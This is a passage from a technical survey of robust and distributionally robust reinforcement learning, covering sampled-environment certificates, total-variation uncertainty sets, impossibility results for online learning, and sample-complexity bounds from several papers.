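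The user should choose $k$ before seeing the values, because the theorem covers only one preset $k$. To compare three choices of $k$ and keep the most attractive one, the user should allow each an error of η/3.

The experiments also use Wilson intervals, so switching to Clopper–Pearson intervals would make the certificates safer.

An earlier method by Rickard, Abate and Margellos (*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, 2023) assumes that the agent knows each sampled MDP exactly. It optimises the policy for the worst sampled model and uses the scenario approach to bound the risk in a new one. This assumption avoids the error of estimating transition probabilities from trajectories, but those probabilities are rarely known in real environments.

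For the drone, the certificate guarantees a success probability of at least 0.71 in at least 97.3% of new environments, with 99% confidence. The average success probability over new environments is therefore at least 0.973 × 0.71 ≈ 0.69. The certificate doesn't limit how badly the policy may do in the remaining 2.7%. It also holds only if environments are drawn independently from an unchanged distribution, so tests on 300 summer days would not support a certificate for winter.

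### Perturbations around one training environment

Often the agent can sample only one environment, such as a simulator, and the real system differs from it in some unknown way. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning handles this by planning for every environment close to the training environment. A common measure of closeness is the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. The user chooses a radius ρ, and the uncertainty set for each state and action is

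$$\Big\{P : \tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|P(s,a,s')-P^\circ(s,a,s')\big|\le\rho\Big\},$$

where $P^\circ$ is now the training environment. More data help the agent locate the centre of this set but do not shrink it.

The agent can get a certificate with its existing methods. If an L1 ball of radius $r$ around the observed frequencies contains the training distribution, then by the triangle inequality a ball of radius $r+2\rho$ contains every perturbed distribution. The agent solves the model with the larger balls, allowing the worst-case distribution to place probability on any state, including those that never followed the action in training. The usual proof then gives a lower bound for every environment in the set.

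With ρ = 0.05, the robot's certificate for route B falls from 0.67 to 0.62, and with unlimited data it would approach 0.75 instead of 0.80. The loss compounds over several steps, so for the five doors with the same lock, the certified probability of getting through falls from 0.46 to 0.34.

The radius ρ is an assumption that cannot be tested with training data. If the real system differs from the simulator by 0.10, a certificate for ρ = 0.05 may not hold.

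### When the agent never visits the states that matter

Most theoretical work on this problem asks for more than a valid lower bound. It asks how much data the agent needs to find a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best possible. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses this definition together with robust regret, which adds up the shortfalls in worst-case value over all the policies the agent follows:

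$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\max_\pi \inf_{P} V^{\pi}_{P} - \inf_{P} V^{\pi_k}_{P}\Big).$$

The agent trains in the unperturbed environment, so it does not lose this reward during training. The measure would matter to a supplier who trains in one system while clients use each new policy in slightly different ones.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that online learning can fail completely. Its example has a good state, which pays 1 per step, and a bad state, which pays nothing. Each run lasts three steps and starts in the good state. In training the agent always stays there, but the worst perturbation moves it to the bad state with probability ρ. There, one of two actions returns it to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a lower probability $q$. The agent has no data from the bad state, so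 it can only guess which action is better.

A wrong guess lowers the worst-case value by $\rho(p-q)$, which is 0.07 per run when $\rho = 0.1$, $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.2$. The two possible environments produce identical training data, so in at least one of them any learner loses at least 0.035 per run on average, however long it trains. An agent with a generative model, a simulator that it can start in any state, could try both actions in the bad state and soon find the better one.

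The agent cannot guarantee that its policy is close to optimal, but it can still certify a valid lower bound on the policy's worst-case value. If it assumes that it never escapes from the bad state, it can certify 2.71 whichever action it picks. The true worst-case values are 2.79 with the right action and 2.72 with the wrong one.

### Assumptions that make online learning possible

*Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) claimed the first regret bound for this setting. It assumed that every action can lead to every state, and derived a sample requirement of about $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions and horizon $H$. Lu and colleagues report that the proof misuses a lemma. A variant of their example also shows why the assumption is too weak. If training leads to the bad state with probability $2^{-H}$, every state is reachable, but the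 agent still needs exponentially many runs to learn anything about the bad state.

Lu and colleagues instead assume that the worst state has a robust value of zero. This holds, for instance, if a crash ends all rewards. The worst perturbation then moves probability to a state where no decision matters. For values $V$ with a minimum of zero,

$$\min_{\mathrm{TV}(P,P^\circ)\le\rho}\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s') \;=\; (1-\rho)\min_{P\le P^\circ/(1-\rho)}\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s').$$

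The right side involves only successors that can occur in training and raises their probabilities by a factor of at most $1/(1-\rho)$. Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues' algorithm needs about $\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With no perturbation, this is the minimax rate for an ordinary MDP. With $H = 50$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the number of episodes is a fifth of that, because a run that may fail with probability 0.1 at every step has only about ten steps that matter. The result applies only when $\varepsilon$ is at most a small constant times $\min\{1, 1/(\rho H)\}$. This minimum is 0.2 in the example. A 2026 revision of the paper applies the method to stock control with shifting demand and extends it to games against an opponent.

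He, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a more general condition in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*. They define $C$ as the largest factor, over all policies, states and steps, by which the worst perturbation increases the probability of being in a state. If a policy reaches a state in one training run out of 10,000 but in one run out of ten after the perturbation, $C$ is at least 1,000. Their algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to $C$, and they prove that this dependence is unavoidable. In their hardest examples, $C$ grows exponentially with the number of actions.

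The results of He and colleagues also cover two other distance measures, the χ² divergence and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The table below compares the requirements, omitting constants and logarithms. In the first row, $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $p_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities.

| Access to the training environment | Distance | Assumption | Data needed |
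|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | Total variation | None | $\min\{H,1/\rho\}H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples |
| Online | Total variation | None | No amount is enough in general |
| Online (Lu and colleagues) | Total variation | Worst state has value 0 | $\min\{H,1/\rho\}H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| Online (He and colleagues) | Total variation | $C$ is bounded | $C\,S^3AH^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
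| Online (He and colleagues) | χ² | $C$ is bounded | $(1+\sqrt\rho)^2\,C\,S^3AH^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |
| Online (He and colleagues) | KL | $C$ is bounded, $p_{\min}$ is known | $\big(1+\tfrac{H\sqrt S}{\rho\,p_{\min}}\big)^2 C\,SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes |

Lu and colleagues cite the generative-model rate from a 2023 result by Shi and colleagues. It has the same form as the rate Lu and colleagues derive, but it counts single transitions in a discounted problem, while theirs counts whole episodes. The bounds from He and colleagues get looser as the problem grows. Even with no perturbation, when $C$ is 1, their total variation bound for 1,000 states and $H$ = 50 is 50 million times the ordinary rate. A user can't calculate $C$ without knowing the environment, so these formulas cannot serve as certificates.

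*Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) states bounds for χ² and KL sets without assuming a zero-value state or a bounded $C$. For χ² sets of radius σ, it states a requirement of $H^5(1+\sigma)SA/\varepsilon^2$ samples. This conflicts with He and colleagues' lower bound, which a simple example supports.

Suppose a run has to pass a series of gates. In training, it passes each gate with probability 1/4 and otherwise ends in a safe state worth 1. After the last gate, one of two actions earns 0.5 and the other earns nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A χ² radius of 3 is just large enough to raise the probability of passing each gate from 1/4 to 1, so the worst-case value depends entirely on the final choice. With 20 gates, only about one training run in a trillion reaches this choice. Each further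 gate quadruples the number of runs needed, so no polynomial in $H$ and $S$ can bound that number.

For KL sets, Ghosh and colleagues' requirement contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, which is about $5\times10^{21}$ even for episodes of five steps, so the bound has no practical use.

Robustness can also reduce performance if the real system is close to the simulator. In a five-state test by He and colleagues, all the robust policies beat an ordinary one only when the perturbation was larger than 0.6.

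### A known list of models, and partly adversarial environments

Sometimes the user has a complete model of every environment that might occur, such as one for dry days and one for wet days. The worst case over these models is then exact and needs no allowance for error, but the best policy is hard to compute. Even with two models, finding the best robust memoryless policy is NP-hard.

Memory can help because the agent can work out which model it is in. In 20 deliveries by route A, the robot fails on average once on a dry day and six times on a wet one, so it could start with A and switch to B if it fails often. Rickard and colleagues warn that policies with unlimited memory may fit the listed models too closely and do worse in new ones. The certificate covers only the listed models, so it would not apply on a day with snow.

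In other problems, part of the environment follows fixed probabilities while an opponent controls the rest. Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that doesn't know which part is which. It first assumes that every state-action pair has fixed probabilities, then plans for the worst case at any pair whose outcomes fail a statistical test of that assumption. Its regret is similar to that of learning in an ordinary MDP. The regret bound covers the total reward collected during learning, so it doesn't guarantee the value of any single policy for later use.

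An opponent may also interfere only occasionally. Dong and colleagues cite a regret bound of order $C'^2+\sqrt K$ for environments where an opponent controls the transitions in $C'$ of $K$ episodes. In a million episodes, about 30 corrupted ones would add as much to this bound as learning does.
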